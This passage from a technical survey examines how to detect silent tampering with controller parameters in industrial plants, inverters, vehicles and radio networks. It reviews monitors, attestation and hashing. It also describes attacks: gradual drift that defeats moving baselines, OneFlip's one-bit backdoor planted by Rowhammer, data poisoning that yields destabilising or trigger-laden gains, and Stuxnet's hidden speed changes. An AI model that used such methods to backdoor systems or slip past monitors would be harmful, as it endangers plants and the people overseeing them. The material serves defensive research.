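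Scadman detected all 36 attacks in a dataset from the testbed. Without the error margins, its false-positive rate was 0.36%, or about 1,800 of the 496,800 samples recorded during a week. With the margins and a tolerance of 5 millimetres in tank level, it produced no false positives. An ordinary desktop computer processed the week's data in 51 hours, so the monitor could easily keep up with the plant.

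None of the 36 attacks altered a stored parameter. According to Zhou and colleagues, who used the same testbed's data, 19 changed the values of actuators and 17 changed sensor readings. The actuator attacks are more relevant here because a PLC with an altered parameter also sends wrong actuator commands. But a pump that is off when it should be on is a more obvious error than a slightly weak gain, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence that subtle changes would be detected. The monitor that Zhou and colleagues built from data alone scored 0.83 on this testbed, with false alarms on 0.68% of healthy samples.

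Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2021), in *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions*, altered the control programs themselves. They call their method behavioural attestation because it checks a controller's behaviour, whereas ordinary attestation checks its stored contents. They translated the PLC programs into Python and checked the translations against recorded data. They then ran the translated programs offline on many random combinations of the most important inputs, and trained neural networks to predict the resulting commands. A small independent computer could compare these predictions with the commands of the real PLCs. The preparation does not disturb the plant, so the training data can include conditions that would be dangerous to create there.

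In one example, an attacker sets two values in the program to zero, which keeps the plant's inlet valve shut permanently. The networks detected all 120 program changes that altered the commands, but the method cannot detect a change that leaves every command the same. The networks' accuracy was close to 100%, but a plant needs more than that, because at one comparison a second, a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time still raises about nine false alarms a day.

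An operator could avoid prediction errors by running the offline copy directly, but Chen and colleagues prefer neural networks because they keep the program's code private and are hard to fool. Even an attacker who knew the networks' parameters could not, in practice, alter a PLC's behaviour and also make the networks consistently predict the wrong commands by slightly disturbing their inputs.

### Checking commands inside protected hardware

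A monitor on the controller's own processor can read the controller's signals without the extra connection a separate computer needs, and it can stop a bad command before it reaches the actuator. However, an intruder who takes over the processor could switch the monitor off. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) therefore places the monitor in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory ordinary software cannot access. The protected software receives the sensor readings first and passes them to the controller. It also stores the intended parameters and uses a model of normal behaviour to calculate the range in which the command should lie. If the command falls outside this range, a recovery policy takes over.

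The controller stays outside the protected area. Protected code should be short enough to verify, which Longari and colleagues point out would be particularly difficult for a controller based on machine learning. Updating a protected controller would also require a way to write to the protected area, which an attacker might exploit.

One prototype for a car's antilock brakes used a PID controller on a small ARM processor. The threat model covered attackers who alter the controller's gains, setpoint or output. The check for these attacks added very little computing time, and its detection speed depended on how far the altered command was from the correct one.

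The running example shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose the permitted range extends 0.3 either side of the intended command. With K = 0.2, the command is wrong by 0.8 times the deviation, so it leaves the range when the deviation exceeds 0.375, which happens in about 87% of samples. With K = 0.9, the command is wrong by only a tenth of the deviation, so an alarm requires a deviation above 3, which happens in about one sample in 80. A tighter range would detect the weaker change sooner but would require a more accurate model of normal behaviour.

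Protected hardware can still receive false inputs. Longari and colleagues assume that the readings arriving over the car's network are genuine and leave network security to other defences.

### Altered gains that leave a loop at rest

All these monitors need excitation, so an attacker can hide a change by making it while the plant is at rest. The inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid are a practical example. An inverter must deliver current in step with the grid's voltage, so it uses a phase-locked loop to track the voltage's position within its cycle, called the phase. In *Exposing the Invisible*, Alexakis, Drewniak and Konstantinou (2026) analysed what happens when an attacker overwrites this loop's gains through the plant's supervisory software.

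Let δ be the phase error, z the loop's accumulated correction, ω_g the grid's frequency and ω_n its nominal frequency. The loop has a proportional gain k_p and an integral gain k_i. Writing δ′ and z′ for the rates of change, with the voltage scaled to 1:

δ′ = ω_g − ω_n − k_p sin δ − z

z′ = k_i sin δ

At rest, δ′ and z′ are both zero. The equation for z′ then gives δ = 0, and the equation for δ′ gives z = ω_g − ω_n. Neither gain appears in these results, so an attacker can overwrite both without changing δ or z. The exception is setting k_i to exactly zero. The loop then settles with a phase error whenever the grid is off its nominal frequency, and the inverter's protection disconnects it.

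The consequences appear at the next disturbance. Many inverters now also help stabilise the grid's frequency and voltage, using a phase-locked loop to measure the frequency. In simulations of a small grid with high-resistance lines, Alexakis and colleagues found that the voltage took 0.1 to 300 milliseconds to recover from a sudden load, depending on the loop's speed and the power controller's limits. On a weak grid, a loop that was too slow or too fast could make the whole system unstable.

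### Making the resting point depend on the gains

Their remedy is to rearrange the loop so that its resting point reveals its gains:

δ′ = ω_g − ω_N − k_i z

z′ = δ − k_p z

Here δ is the error of an internal phase estimate, and ω_N is a constant that the plant's operator chooses and keeps secret. Setting both rates to zero now gives:

z = (ω_g − ω_N) / k_i

δ = k_p(ω_g − ω_N) / k_i

In the ordinary loop, the software multiplies by k_i before accumulating, so z is the frequency correction and has to match the grid whatever the gain is. The new loop multiplies after accumulating, so if k_i falls to a third of its value, z has to triple to supply the same correction. The loop finally adds k_p z to its internal phase, which cancels the internal error at rest, so the inverter still receives the right phase. For small disturbances, the new loop responds exactly like the ordinary one.

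Alexakis and colleagues tested the design with hardware in the loop, meaning that a real-time computer ran the controller while an emulator played the part of the inverter and the grid. They made four changes to the gains. The formulas predict the following effects on the resting values:

| Change to the gains | Effect on z | Effect on δ |
|---|---|---|
| k_i cut to a third | Triples | Triples |
| k_p halved and k_i tripled | Falls to a third | Falls to a sixth |
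| k_p doubled | None | Doubles |
| k_p cut by 20% | None | Falls by 20% |

The monitor detected all four changes. The 20% cut was the hardest test, because the grid was unbalanced and distorted, and the change came 1.5 seconds after a voltage sag ended. A 2024 detector by Bamigbade, Dvorkin and Karri, which looks for a phase error in the ordinary loop, missed every change.

The alarms came after about 0.8 seconds on the balanced grid and 1 second on the distorted one. The monitor compares each resting value with its value a short time earlier and raises an alarm only if the difference persists for a chosen dwell time. This was 0.8 seconds in the balanced tests and 1 second in the distorted one, which accounts for most of the delay. The filters settled within about 0.38 seconds and the loop within about 0.08 seconds, so the dwell time could have been shorter, but ordinary disturbances might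 then have caused false alarms. Alexakis and colleagues generally favour a longer dwell time because a damaging disturbance is unlikely to arrive within a few seconds of the attack.

They argue that a sufficient dwell time rules out false alarms altogether because the grid's frequency is practically constant over a few seconds. They give no measured false-alarm rate to support this, and their formulas give some reason to doubt it. In the balanced tests, ω_N corresponded to 49.9 hertz. If the grid's frequency rises from 50 to 50.05 hertz, its difference from ω_N grows from 0.1 to 0.15 hertz, and both resting values increase by half, as they would if k_i were cut by a third. In the distorted test, ω_N corresponded to 46 hertz, and the same rise in frequency would move the resting values by only about 1%. Choosing an ω_N far from the grid's frequency therefore helps a good deal. A monitor could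 also correct for the grid's frequency, which the loop already measures.

The monitor needs z and δ, which are internal values of the controller, so it does not rely on outputs alone. It does not read the gains, but an operator who knows ω_N can calculate them from the two resting values.

Alexakis and colleagues suggest a similar change for any controller with a proportional and an integral term. The software multiplies the target in the proportional term by a constant below 1, which makes the accumulated error at rest depend on both gains. Because this gives only one number for two gains, an attacker who knew the constant could raise both gains together in a way that left the accumulated error unchanged. The attack would then stay hidden until the load on the plant changed.

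### Secret challenges and watermarks

Sending extra signals through the controller is another way to supply excitation. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (Schlor and Allgöwer, 2026) presents a method for controllers that run on a cloud server whose memory the operator cannot inspect. The controller must be linear and stable, but it may have internal state. The plant encrypts its measurements in a way that lets the server compute on them without reading them.

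At each step, the plant sends several copies of the true measurement, mixed in a secret order with artificial sine waves. A linear controller changes a sine wave's amplitude and timing but not its frequency, and the plant's software can calculate these changes in advance. The software accepts the command only if every sine wave comes back as expected and all copies of the true measurement produce the same command.

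To falsify only the real command, a malicious server has to guess which signals are copies of the measurement. With three copies and three sine waves, there are 20 possible choices, so it succeeds one time in 20. With ten of each, the chance is one in 184,756. The plant can also change the order of the signals whenever it resets the encrypted controller. The server then has to guess correctly every time, and with three of each, its chance over five periods is one in 3.2 million. Replaying old answers also fails, because the server cannot time the recording to match without the frequencies.

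An altered parameter is easier to detect than selective cheating because it affects the challenges as well as the true measurements. In the running example, a sine-wave challenge of amplitude 1 should come back with amplitude 1, but with K = 0.2 it comes back with amplitude 0.2, so the first nonzero sample is enough to detect the change. The challenge never reaches the actuator, and the test works even when the plant is at rest.

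An attacker could design a change that leaves the controller's response intact at the challenge frequencies but degrades it elsewhere. The frequencies must therefore stay secret, and using more of them makes such a change harder to hide. Schlor and Allgöwer give no probability for this attack, because it depends on how complicated a controller the attacker can install. If the controller's design is public, they recommend placing a challenge near the frequencies where the control loop is least robust.

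Encryption also prevents the problem that Hoque and colleagues identified for image classifiers, because the server cannot recognise the tests. The guarantees come from proofs rather than trials with a plant, and they assume exact arithmetic. Practical encryption schemes introduce small errors, so the verifier must tolerate some difference. Schlor and Allgöwer leave the choice of tolerance to future work.

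Cryptographic proofs are an alternative for controllers whose data need not be secret. A short proof of correct computation lets an independent checker verify a flight-control command without running a second controller. Schlor and Allgöwer cite work by Reinhart and colleagues, who used such proofs to verify flight controllers in 2023 and extended the method to controllers with memory in 2025.

Physical watermarking, by contrast, sends its test signal through the plant. Software adds a small secret random signal to each command and checks for its effect in the measurements. Schlor and Allgöwer mention it as a defence against replay. It works well for this because a replayed recording contains the effects of an old watermark. It does not make the standard residual sensitive to an altered gain, because the watermarked command still cancels out. It does help a test of the plant's response, because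 it excites the plant.

In the running example, suppose the watermark has a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise acting on the plant. Half of each command reaches the plant's deviation, so the watermark raises the mean squared deviation by 25%. For a change to K = 0.9, at one false alarm per million samples, the expected detection delay falls from about 7,700 samples without the watermark to 6,200 with it. A watermark with three times the standard deviation cuts the delay to about 2,400 samples, but raises the mean squared deviation to more than triple its value without a watermark. In this loop, the delay falls by exactly the same factor as the mean squared deviation rises.

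That trade-off is poor if the monitor can compare the commands with the intended ones, which cuts the delay to about 19 samples without disturbing the plant. Watermarks are more useful when the monitor cannot access the commands or there is reason to suspect a replay. Chen and colleagues describe a related proposal by Valente and colleagues, in which a verifier briefly introduces false control signals and compares the plant's reaction with a model. This test disturbs the plant only during checks, which are also the only times it can detect a change.

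### Baselines that follow the data

Plants age and operating conditions change, so engineers often let a monitor update its baseline from recent data. An attacker can exploit this by changing parameters slowly. Suppose a monitor estimates the gain in the running example once a day and raises an alarm if the estimate differs by more than 0.05 from the average of the previous ten days. If an attacker lowers the gain by 0.005 a day, it stays within 0.0275 of that average and reaches 0.2 after 160 days without an alarm. A monitor that compared the gain with its original value would raise the alarm on the eleventh day.

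In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested gradual attacks on a system that schedules jet engine maintenance. A neural network predicts an engine's remaining life from simulated sensor data, and a monitor compares each prediction with the last 30 it accepted. An attacker who knew the monitor's limits and shifted the predictions gradually could make the system order unnecessary maintenance in 63.8% of cases where the engine was healthy. The monitor caught none of these attacks before the first wrong decision.

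When Arunkumar and colleagues replaced the moving baseline with a fixed range of plausible values, the range was too loose and the attacker succeeded in every case. Updating the baseline only at a trusted inspection every 25 operating cycles reduced the success rate to 48.0%, but with 50 cycles between inspections it was 65.5%, because the baseline had become out of date. The attack altered sensor data, not the network's parameters, but a gradual change to the parameters could also shift a moving baseline and go undetected.

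Scadman has a milder form of this weakness. It accepts each plant state that falls within its margins and predicts the next one from there, so an attacker can push the plant a little further in every cycle. Adepu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the safety limits in the PLC programs to stop the drift before it becomes dangerous. That protection is weaker if the attacker has also altered the limits, although the merged program still contains the original limits and would act when the plant reached them.

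### From conventional to learned controllers

None of these studies altered the parameters of a learned controller, though several used learned components elsewhere:

| Work | System under test | Changes considered | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | PID controller in a simulated grid; water plant | Gains and commands; sensor and actuator values | The search for the control law |
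| Adepu and colleagues | Programs of six PLCs | Sensor and actuator values | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Programs of six PLCs | Program code | The monitor |
| Longari and colleagues | PID controller for brakes | Gains, setpoint and commands | None |
| Alexakis and colleagues | Phase-locked loop | Gains | None |
| Schlor and Allgöwer | Linear controller, by proof only | Falsified computation | None |
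| Arunkumar and colleagues | Maintenance system with a predictor of engine life and a language-model planner | Sensor data; text that the planner reads | The predictor and the planner |

Comparing each command with the one the intended rule would have produced should work just as well for a neural network policy, because the comparison does not depend on how engineers arrived at the rule. It may even be easier to set up. A trained network is already a self-contained program, so an operator can run a second copy of the file, whereas Chen and colleagues first had to translate six PLC programs and validate the translations. CyFence could protect a learned controller in much the same way if someone can calculate useful bounds for its commands.

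The methods that exploit a simple control law transfer less well to neural networks. Zhou and colleagues say that their search cannot handle model predictive control. A network with 15 inputs and thousands of weights is also unlikely to reduce to a short formula. The sine-wave challenges need a linear controller, because a nonlinear network generally distorts a sine wave. An operator would instead have to record the network's outputs for chosen inputs, as with ordinary test queries. The redesigned phase-locked loop depends on a resting point that engineers can calculate from two gains, and a typical neural network has no equivalent.

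These methods still work when an AI agent tunes a conventional controller, as long as the gains stay fixed for a while. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.7 hours of training to recover the grid controller's law, so their method could not keep up with an agent that issues new gains every second. The redesigned loop reacts within about a second, but it also reacts to authorised changes, and Alexakis and colleagues leave the operator to distinguish these from unauthorised ones. A monitor for a frequently retuned controller would need a trusted record of each authorised update.

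These detection rates cannot be assumed to hold for neural networks. Each gain of a PID controller affects the command over nearly the whole operating range, so almost any disturbance helps reveal a change. A weight in a neural network, however, may affect the command only for inputs that activate its unit. If the plant rarely produces those inputs, a monitor that would detect an altered PID gain within seconds could run for months before the altered weight causes a wrong command.

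## Prototypes: checking the stored parameters directly

An altered weight may not cause a wrong command for months, but it differs from its approved value as soon as someone changes it. Checking the stored parameters can detect that difference immediately, without needing an input that exposes it.

### From a hash to a remote report

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a digest of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Some different files must share a digest, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. The weights and biases of Hegre and colleagues' drone network take up about 13 kilobytes at 32 bits each, and a 32-byte digest is enough to identify them.

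A digest alone reliably detects only accidental changes, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the recorded digest too. Developers therefore sign the digest with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. An old file keeps its valid signature, so the device must also refuse versions older than the one it already has.

The intruder may instead alter the software that checks signatures. Secure boot prevents this with a chain of checks. Permanent code in the chip verifies the first program, which verifies the next, and so on up to the program that loads the parameters. Measured boot lets each program start but records its digest in a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). Software can add to the TPM's record but can't rewrite it.

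Once the parameters are in working memory, a monitor can hash them again at intervals. In remote attestation, the device also reports the resulting digest to another computer. That computer first sends a random number, which the device signs together with the digest, using a key that never leaves the security hardware. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old report.

| Step | What a pass establishes | What the operator must trust |
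|---|---|---|
| Hash of the approved file | The file is the one on record | The record, and the people who approved the file |
| Signature | A holder of the private key approved the file | The private key and its users; the public key on the device |
| Secure boot | The device started with approved software | The permanent code and keys in the chip, and every program in the chain |
| Repeated check in memory | The working copy matched when the monitor read it | The program that reads the memory, and the place that holds the reference digest |
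| Remote attestation | The device recently reported a match | The measuring program, the signing key and the verifier's list of approved digests |

A digest also covers only what goes into it. Hashing only the drone's weights, for example, would miss a changed thrust coefficient.

### One altered bit

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that plants a dormant backdoor in an image classifier by flipping one bit of one weight. On average, the backdoor worked on 99.6% of attempts, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%. In the best case for the attacker, accuracy fell by 0.005%.

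If 0.06% of ordinary images change label, a tester needs about 7,700 of them for a 99% chance of seeing a difference. At 0.005%, the tester needs about 92,000. If the change affects only inputs that contain the trigger, no number of ordinary images will reveal it. A hash of the weights exposes all three changes equally well because it depends on the stored bits, not on how often the change alters a label.

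For the same reason, a mismatch does not show how serious the change is. In the running example, gains of 0.2 and 0.99 both cause a mismatch, and so does a harmless reordering of a network's units. The operator learns only that the stored numbers differ from the approved ones, which is usually reason enough to reload the approved ones.

### After loading

Hashing a very large model takes time, so some prototypes move the work to the graphics processor. *Sentry* (2025) hashes a model there and checks its signature. Its speed advantage was greatest for the largest model tested, which had 1.6 billion parameters. One version needs as much extra memory as the model itself takes up. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also focuses on verifying models as they load.

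Such a check catches a swapped file, but the controller may then run for months from a copy in working memory. Rowhammer, the technique behind OneFlip, alters that copy. A program accesses one row of memory cells so often that electrical interference flips bits in a neighbouring row, which the program may not have permission to write to. The file on disk is unchanged, so its signature stays valid. Compromised firmware and malicious software with high privileges can also rewrite weights after loading.

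*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured how few bits an attacker needs to flip to ruin a network's accuracy. Flipping the signs of two chosen weights cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by 99.8%. Two sign flips also reduced the accuracy of a language model with 30 billion parameters from 78% to zero on a set of mathematics problems. By contrast, even 100,000 randomly chosen sign flips had no consistent effect on many of the 48 image classifiers tested.

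But one random flip in the top bit of a weight's exponent, which changes the weight's size enormously, cut the same language model's accuracy to 6%. A check that examines only outputs would quickly detect collapses like these. OneFlip is harder to detect this way because the network behaves almost as before. None of these experiments altered a controller, so the number of bits needed to disable one remains unknown.

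The OneFlip attack requires the attacker to know the weights and to run code on the same physical machine. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* reports that the research paper rated the practical risk as low, but that Qiang Zeng, who led the team, later called it high for an attacker with moderate resources, because many models are public and cloud customers share machines. An attacker has fewer opportunities to run code beside a controller that runs on a dedicated processor.

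### Error-correcting memory and checks during use

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each word of data. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit per word and detects two, which suits errors caused by stray particles and ageing chips. It is much weaker against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can flip several bits in the same word. *BARE-AI* (2026) goes further and calls it ineffective against such attacks.

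Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, protected the most sensitive layers of an image classifier with a code that could repair up to four errors in each group of weights, then flipped 500 chosen bits. When neighbouring weights shared a group, 22 groups received more errors than the code could repair, and accuracy fell to 10.1%. The same flips put at most three errors in any group when a secret key scattered the weights among groups, so the code repaired them all and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

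Other schemes check weights while the network is running. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) adds up the weights in each group as the processor fetches them and compares two bits of the sum with a stored reference. A secret key determines which weights are negated in the sum, so that an attacker can't easily choose two bit flips that cancel. The method detected 9.6 of 10 chosen flips on average, added less than 1% to the running time and needed 5.6 kilobytes to store its references.

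RADAR then sets every weight in a suspect group to zero. This raised an image classifier's accuracy from 0.18% to between 61% and 66%, depending on the group size. Its accuracy before the attack was about 70%. Zero is a poor emergency value for a controller. In the running example, a controller with a gain of zero would stop correcting deviations, so an operator would do better to reload the approved value or switch to another controller.

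Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a hash of only 8 bits for each layer they check. It starts with a running value and combines it with each byte of the weights in turn:

h(m) = T[h(m−1) ⊕ x(m)]

Here x(m) is the next byte, ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and T is a shuffled table of the 256 possible values. Both operations are reversible, so if one byte changes, the running value changes at that point and stays different through all the unaltered bytes that follow. The hash therefore detects every change to a single byte. If several bytes change, a later one can cancel the difference, but only one of its 256 possible values does so. The chance of missing such a change is 1 in 256, or 0.4%, for each affected layer.

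In tests, HASHTAG detected every attack with no false alarms and added less than 1% to the running time. To save computation, it hashes only the layers where bit flips would damage accuracy most. A backdoor that barely affects accuracy might be in another layer, so an operator worried about dormant changes should hash every layer. The short hash also works only if the table and the order of the bytes stay secret, because an attacker who knew both could work out the one value that cancels a change.

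Rahaman and colleagues also designed a circuit that checks each block of 16 weights on its way from memory to the processor. The check bits replace the lowest-order bits of the weights, so they take up no extra memory. The circuit has not yet been manufactured, but according to the design tools it would add 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its power, without delaying the processor. Rahaman and colleagues report that it detects every single-bit flip, although the layout they describe seems to leave two unimportant bits of each 128-bit block unchecked.

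Checking at every fetch removes the interval between periodic checks. But the circuit uses an error-detecting code instead of a cryptographic hash, and certain patterns of five or more bit flips can turn one valid block into another.

A monitor that can't read the weights may still be able to detect a change from the processor's activity. *BARE-AI* does this using built-in performance monitors and detected up to 98% of attacks on image models.

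### Attestation on industrial controllers

*AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for PLCs, the industrial computers that also run the water-treatment testbed in Singapore. Operators keep PLCs for decades, and in that time quantum computers may become able to forge today's signatures. Some signature schemes should resist quantum computers, but signing and storing every report separately is slow. In tests, one scheme took about 0.25 milliseconds per signature and another took 31.5 milliseconds, while a safe write to disk took 4.2 milliseconds. The prototype therefore signs and stores reports in batches.

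Each PLC shares a secret key with a supervising computer and uses it to attach a short authentication code to every report. The supervising computer checks the code on arrival, so it can reject a wrong digest immediately. It also adds the report to a Merkle tree, which hashes the reports in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one digest represents the whole batch. The computer signs that digest and writes it to disk at a checkpoint.

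With the faster signature scheme, the supervising computer took 4,354 microseconds per report to sign and store every report separately. With one checkpoint per 4,096 reports, it took 4.96 microseconds per report, a reduction of 878 times. Without the disk write, the reduction was 90 times. However, batching delays when outsiders can notice that the supervising computer has suppressed a report. If 100 PLCs each report once a second, a batch of 4,096 takes 41 seconds to fill.

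The shared key also lets the supervising computer forge a PLC's report. To rule this out, the PLC adds a second code made with a key that only it holds, and reveals that key after the checkpoint has fixed the batch. An auditor can then confirm in about 3 microseconds per report that the PLC wrote it.

Producing the reports hardly disturbed the control loop. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer, the control program met its 10-millisecond deadline in all 210,000 test cycles, and the slowest took 317 microseconds to respond. Those tests used a small, ready-made summary of the software's state. Hashing the full installation (6,239 files, 355 megabytes) took 392 milliseconds when the files were already in memory and 8.35 seconds when the computer had to read them from storage. A PLC can't do that in every cycle, but it could hash the files in memory about every four seconds using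 a tenth of one processor core.

The parameters are usually a small part of the installation. At the speed Das and colleagues measured for files in memory, hashing the drone network's 13 kilobytes would take about 14 microseconds. A computer of this class could check every layer of such a network with a full cryptographic hash before each command, instead of checking only the sensitive layers.

### Settings and control applications in radio networks

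Open radio access networks (Open RAN) are mobile networks assembled from equipment by different makers. Several operators may share a radio unit that a third party manages, and they have little means of checking its settings. In *Closing the Visibility Gap*, Yu, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) place a reporting program in the radio unit's controller. The program hashes the running configuration, including the transmission, clock and encryption settings, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. A TPM signs the result, and each operator compares it with the configuration it approved.

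With about 50 configuration files, hashing took 1.3 milliseconds, signing 139 and verification 60, or 200 milliseconds in all. Verification correctly failed when the researchers altered some of the files. The TPM was a software emulation on a desktop computer, so a real chip would give different times. The reporting program can repeat the hash at regular intervals, such as every 300 milliseconds, and whenever it is notified of a configuration change.

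In the published algorithm, the program sends a new report only if the hash has changed. A lack of reports could therefore mean that the settings are intact or that an intruder has disabled the program. AMORT-V1 avoids this ambiguity by having each PLC send numbered reports regularly, so a missing report leaves a gap in the sequence.

Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, propose extending attestation to the applications that control such networks, for instance by steering traffic between cells. Open RAN specifications cover how an operator installs and authenticates these applications but don't require checking that they stay unaltered while running. The platform that hosts an application would send it a random number. The application would hash its program code together with that number, and the platform would compare the hash with one computed from a trusted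 copy. If the two didn't match, the operator's policy would determine whether to isolate, restrict or shut down the application.

The team built a small prototype to show that this is feasible. Checking a 10-megabyte application took less than 40 milliseconds with each of four hash functions. The prototype detected altered and injected code, but not changes elsewhere in memory. It hashes only executable memory, because writable memory changes legitimately during operation.

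This exclusion matters for learned controllers because programs commonly load network weights into writable memory as data. The prototype could therefore confirm that the code was intact even when the weights were wrong. If a network doesn't learn in operation, a developer could fix this by placing its weights in read-only memory and including them in the hash. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a stable reference is hard to define for applications that adapt.

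### Changes between checks and a compromised measuring program

A periodic check can miss a change that someone makes and reverses before the next check. If an altered gain is in place for one second and the monitor checks every ten seconds, the chance of catching it is one in ten. Checking at random times doesn't improve the average chance, but it stops an intruder from planning around the schedule.

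Even a change that stays in place may do harm before the alarm is raised. With a check every 300 milliseconds and 200 milliseconds of processing, the alarm can come half a second after the change. In Eslami and Yu's simulated vehicle, the altered gain produced its largest excursion after one second. An alarm at half a second would leave another half second to respond before that point.

A compromised measuring program is a more fundamental problem. It can keep a clean copy of the parameters, hash it, and return a correct, fresh and properly signed answer while the controller runs on different parameters. Das and colleagues exclude a compromised measuring program from their threat model, along with changes to memory after the measurement. In the radio-application prototype, the measuring program runs inside the application it checks, so an intruder who controls the application may control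 the measurement too.

The usual defense is to run the measuring program where an intruder can't alter it. Yu and colleagues use measured boot to show that the correct reporting program started. If tampering during operation is a concern, they suggest running the program in a trusted execution environment, like the one in CyFence. The protected program must also read the memory the controller actually uses. If it gets the current settings from the radio's ordinary software, that software can supply the approved values while the radio uses others.

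### Parameters that were wrong when signed

A hash can confirm that the parameters are the approved ones even if they should never have been approved. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) considers an engineer who calculates a gain directly from recordings of a linear plant. It proves that an attacker who alters the recorded states beforehand can cause the resulting gain to destabilize the plant, without knowing the plant's equations or the engineer's method.

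The running example shows how this works. The true plant follows x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k), apart from noise. The attacker adds twice the current deviation to each recorded next deviation, so that the data appear to come from this plant:

x(k+1) = 3x(k) + 0.5u(k)

With u = −Kx, the apparent loop multiplies each deviation by 3 − 0.5K. The engineer needs this factor to lie between −1 and 1, so they choose a gain between 4 and 8. The true factor is 1 − 0.5K, which lies between −1 and −3 for those gains, so every gain that stabilises the apparent plant makes the real deviation grow at each step. The engineer then signs the chosen gain, and every later hash check passes.

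An attack this crude should fail at the first trial run. An engineer might also notice that in the data, a deviation triples when the controller does nothing, which is implausible for most plants.

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues describe a subtler version in *BADControl*. They poisoned the data used to tune two kinds of car controller, PID and the linear-quadratic regulator, which chooses gains by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors and commands. The resulting gains work normally but strongly amplify disturbances at one frequency. Another driver can then trigger the fault by speeding up and slowing down at that frequency.

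In simulated cruise control, the attack caused a crash every time, but the same manoeuvre caused none with clean gains. A standard tool that searches for dangerous driving situations found only one crash in 30 trials. The case also shows that a dormant fault can exist in a handful of gains, without a neural network.

The best defence comes before signing. Burbano and colleagues tune the controller so that no frequency is amplified beyond a limit, even if someone has altered the data within assumed bounds. In their simulations, this prevented the attacker from causing a crash. Developers can also hash and sign recordings as the sensors produce them, which protects the data from changes in storage but not from a compromised sensor.

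A signature check also cannot detect a bad gain that a corrupted AI agent issues through the proper channel, because the hash matches what the agent sent.

### Controllers that keep learning

A controller that adjusts its parameters during operation has no fixed digest. If it learns in occasional steps, developers can train a separate copy and have the running controller accept new parameters only as a signed update with a higher version number. The digest then stays constant between updates. Someone has to test each update before signing it, and the reference digest has to change when the update is installed, or the monitor will raise an alarm over an authorised change.

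Signed updates are impractical when parameters change in every control cycle. A monitor can still hash the parts that stay fixed, which are the learning program, its learning rate and its limits. It can also check that the changing parameters stay within a permitted range. If engineers allow the running example's gain to vary only between 0.8 and 1.2, the monitor can flag a value of 0.2 immediately.

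Ranges are much less useful for neural networks. Flipping a weight's sign leaves its size unchanged, so the two flips that disabled ResNet-50 would pass any limit on the size of individual weights. Tighter limits around each weight's starting value would catch them, but would also restrict what the controller can learn.

The controller can also log every change, with its time, the data that caused it and the digest of the previous entry, so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If the learning rule is deterministic, an auditor can rerun it on the logged data and compare the results. A bit flip or a direct write to memory would then appear as a change that the rule did not produce. This check would miss changes caused by poisoned data, because rerunning the rule on that data produces the same parameters.

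The auditor should also compare the latest entry with the first. In a slow drift, like the one a moving baseline fails to detect, each entry on its own looks like ordinary learning.

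## Field evidence: incidents, audits and hardware fleets

Attackers have been making silent changes in real plants since at least the 2000s. Investigators have reconstructed several cases in enough detail to show what changed, what the operators saw and how the change was discovered. The controllers were conventional PLCs, but the attackers often targeted limits, scaling constants and calibrations, which a neural network controller also relies on.

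### Stuxnet and the stored maximum speed

Stuxnet was malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. A centrifuge motor's speed follows the frequency of its electricity supply, which a frequency converter sets on instructions from a programmable logic controller (PLC).

According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, each converter takes its speed command as a percentage of a stored maximum frequency. Stuxnet rewrote the maximum and then commanded 100%. It first monitored the drives for about 13 days to confirm they were running normally, between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Then it set the maximum to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, which made the rotors spin a third faster than usual. About 27 days later it set the maximum to 2 hertz and then to 1,064, over 50 minutes. After another 27 days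 the cycle began again. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that slowing the rotors was also dangerous, because they normally run above certain critical speeds at which they vibrate, and a rotor can break each time it passes through one.

A limit on the command would not have stopped this, because 100% is a valid command whatever the maximum is. The stored maximum torque on the InnoCube satellite has the same weakness. A limit on the stored maximum itself would have caught 1,410 hertz and 2 hertz, but not 1,064 hertz, which is within the normal range.

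The altered speeds lasted 65 minutes in every 53 days or so, less than a thousandth of the time, and stayed hidden because the readings were wrong. An inspector who measured the true speed at one random moment each day would have needed more than three years, on average, to catch an attack. Measuring the true speed continuously would have caught the first attack within minutes, since 1,410 hertz is far outside the normal range.

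### Normal readings and clean code

Symantec and Langner explain the wrong readings differently. According to Symantec, Stuxnet recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to the plant's monitoring software during the sabotage. Langner calls this a common misconception and says Stuxnet suspended the PLC's own program, which would normally have refreshed the speed values in memory. The monitoring software would then have kept reading the last values from before the attack. He is not certain that the plant displayed these speeds. On either account, any screen that did would have shown a normal, constant speed.

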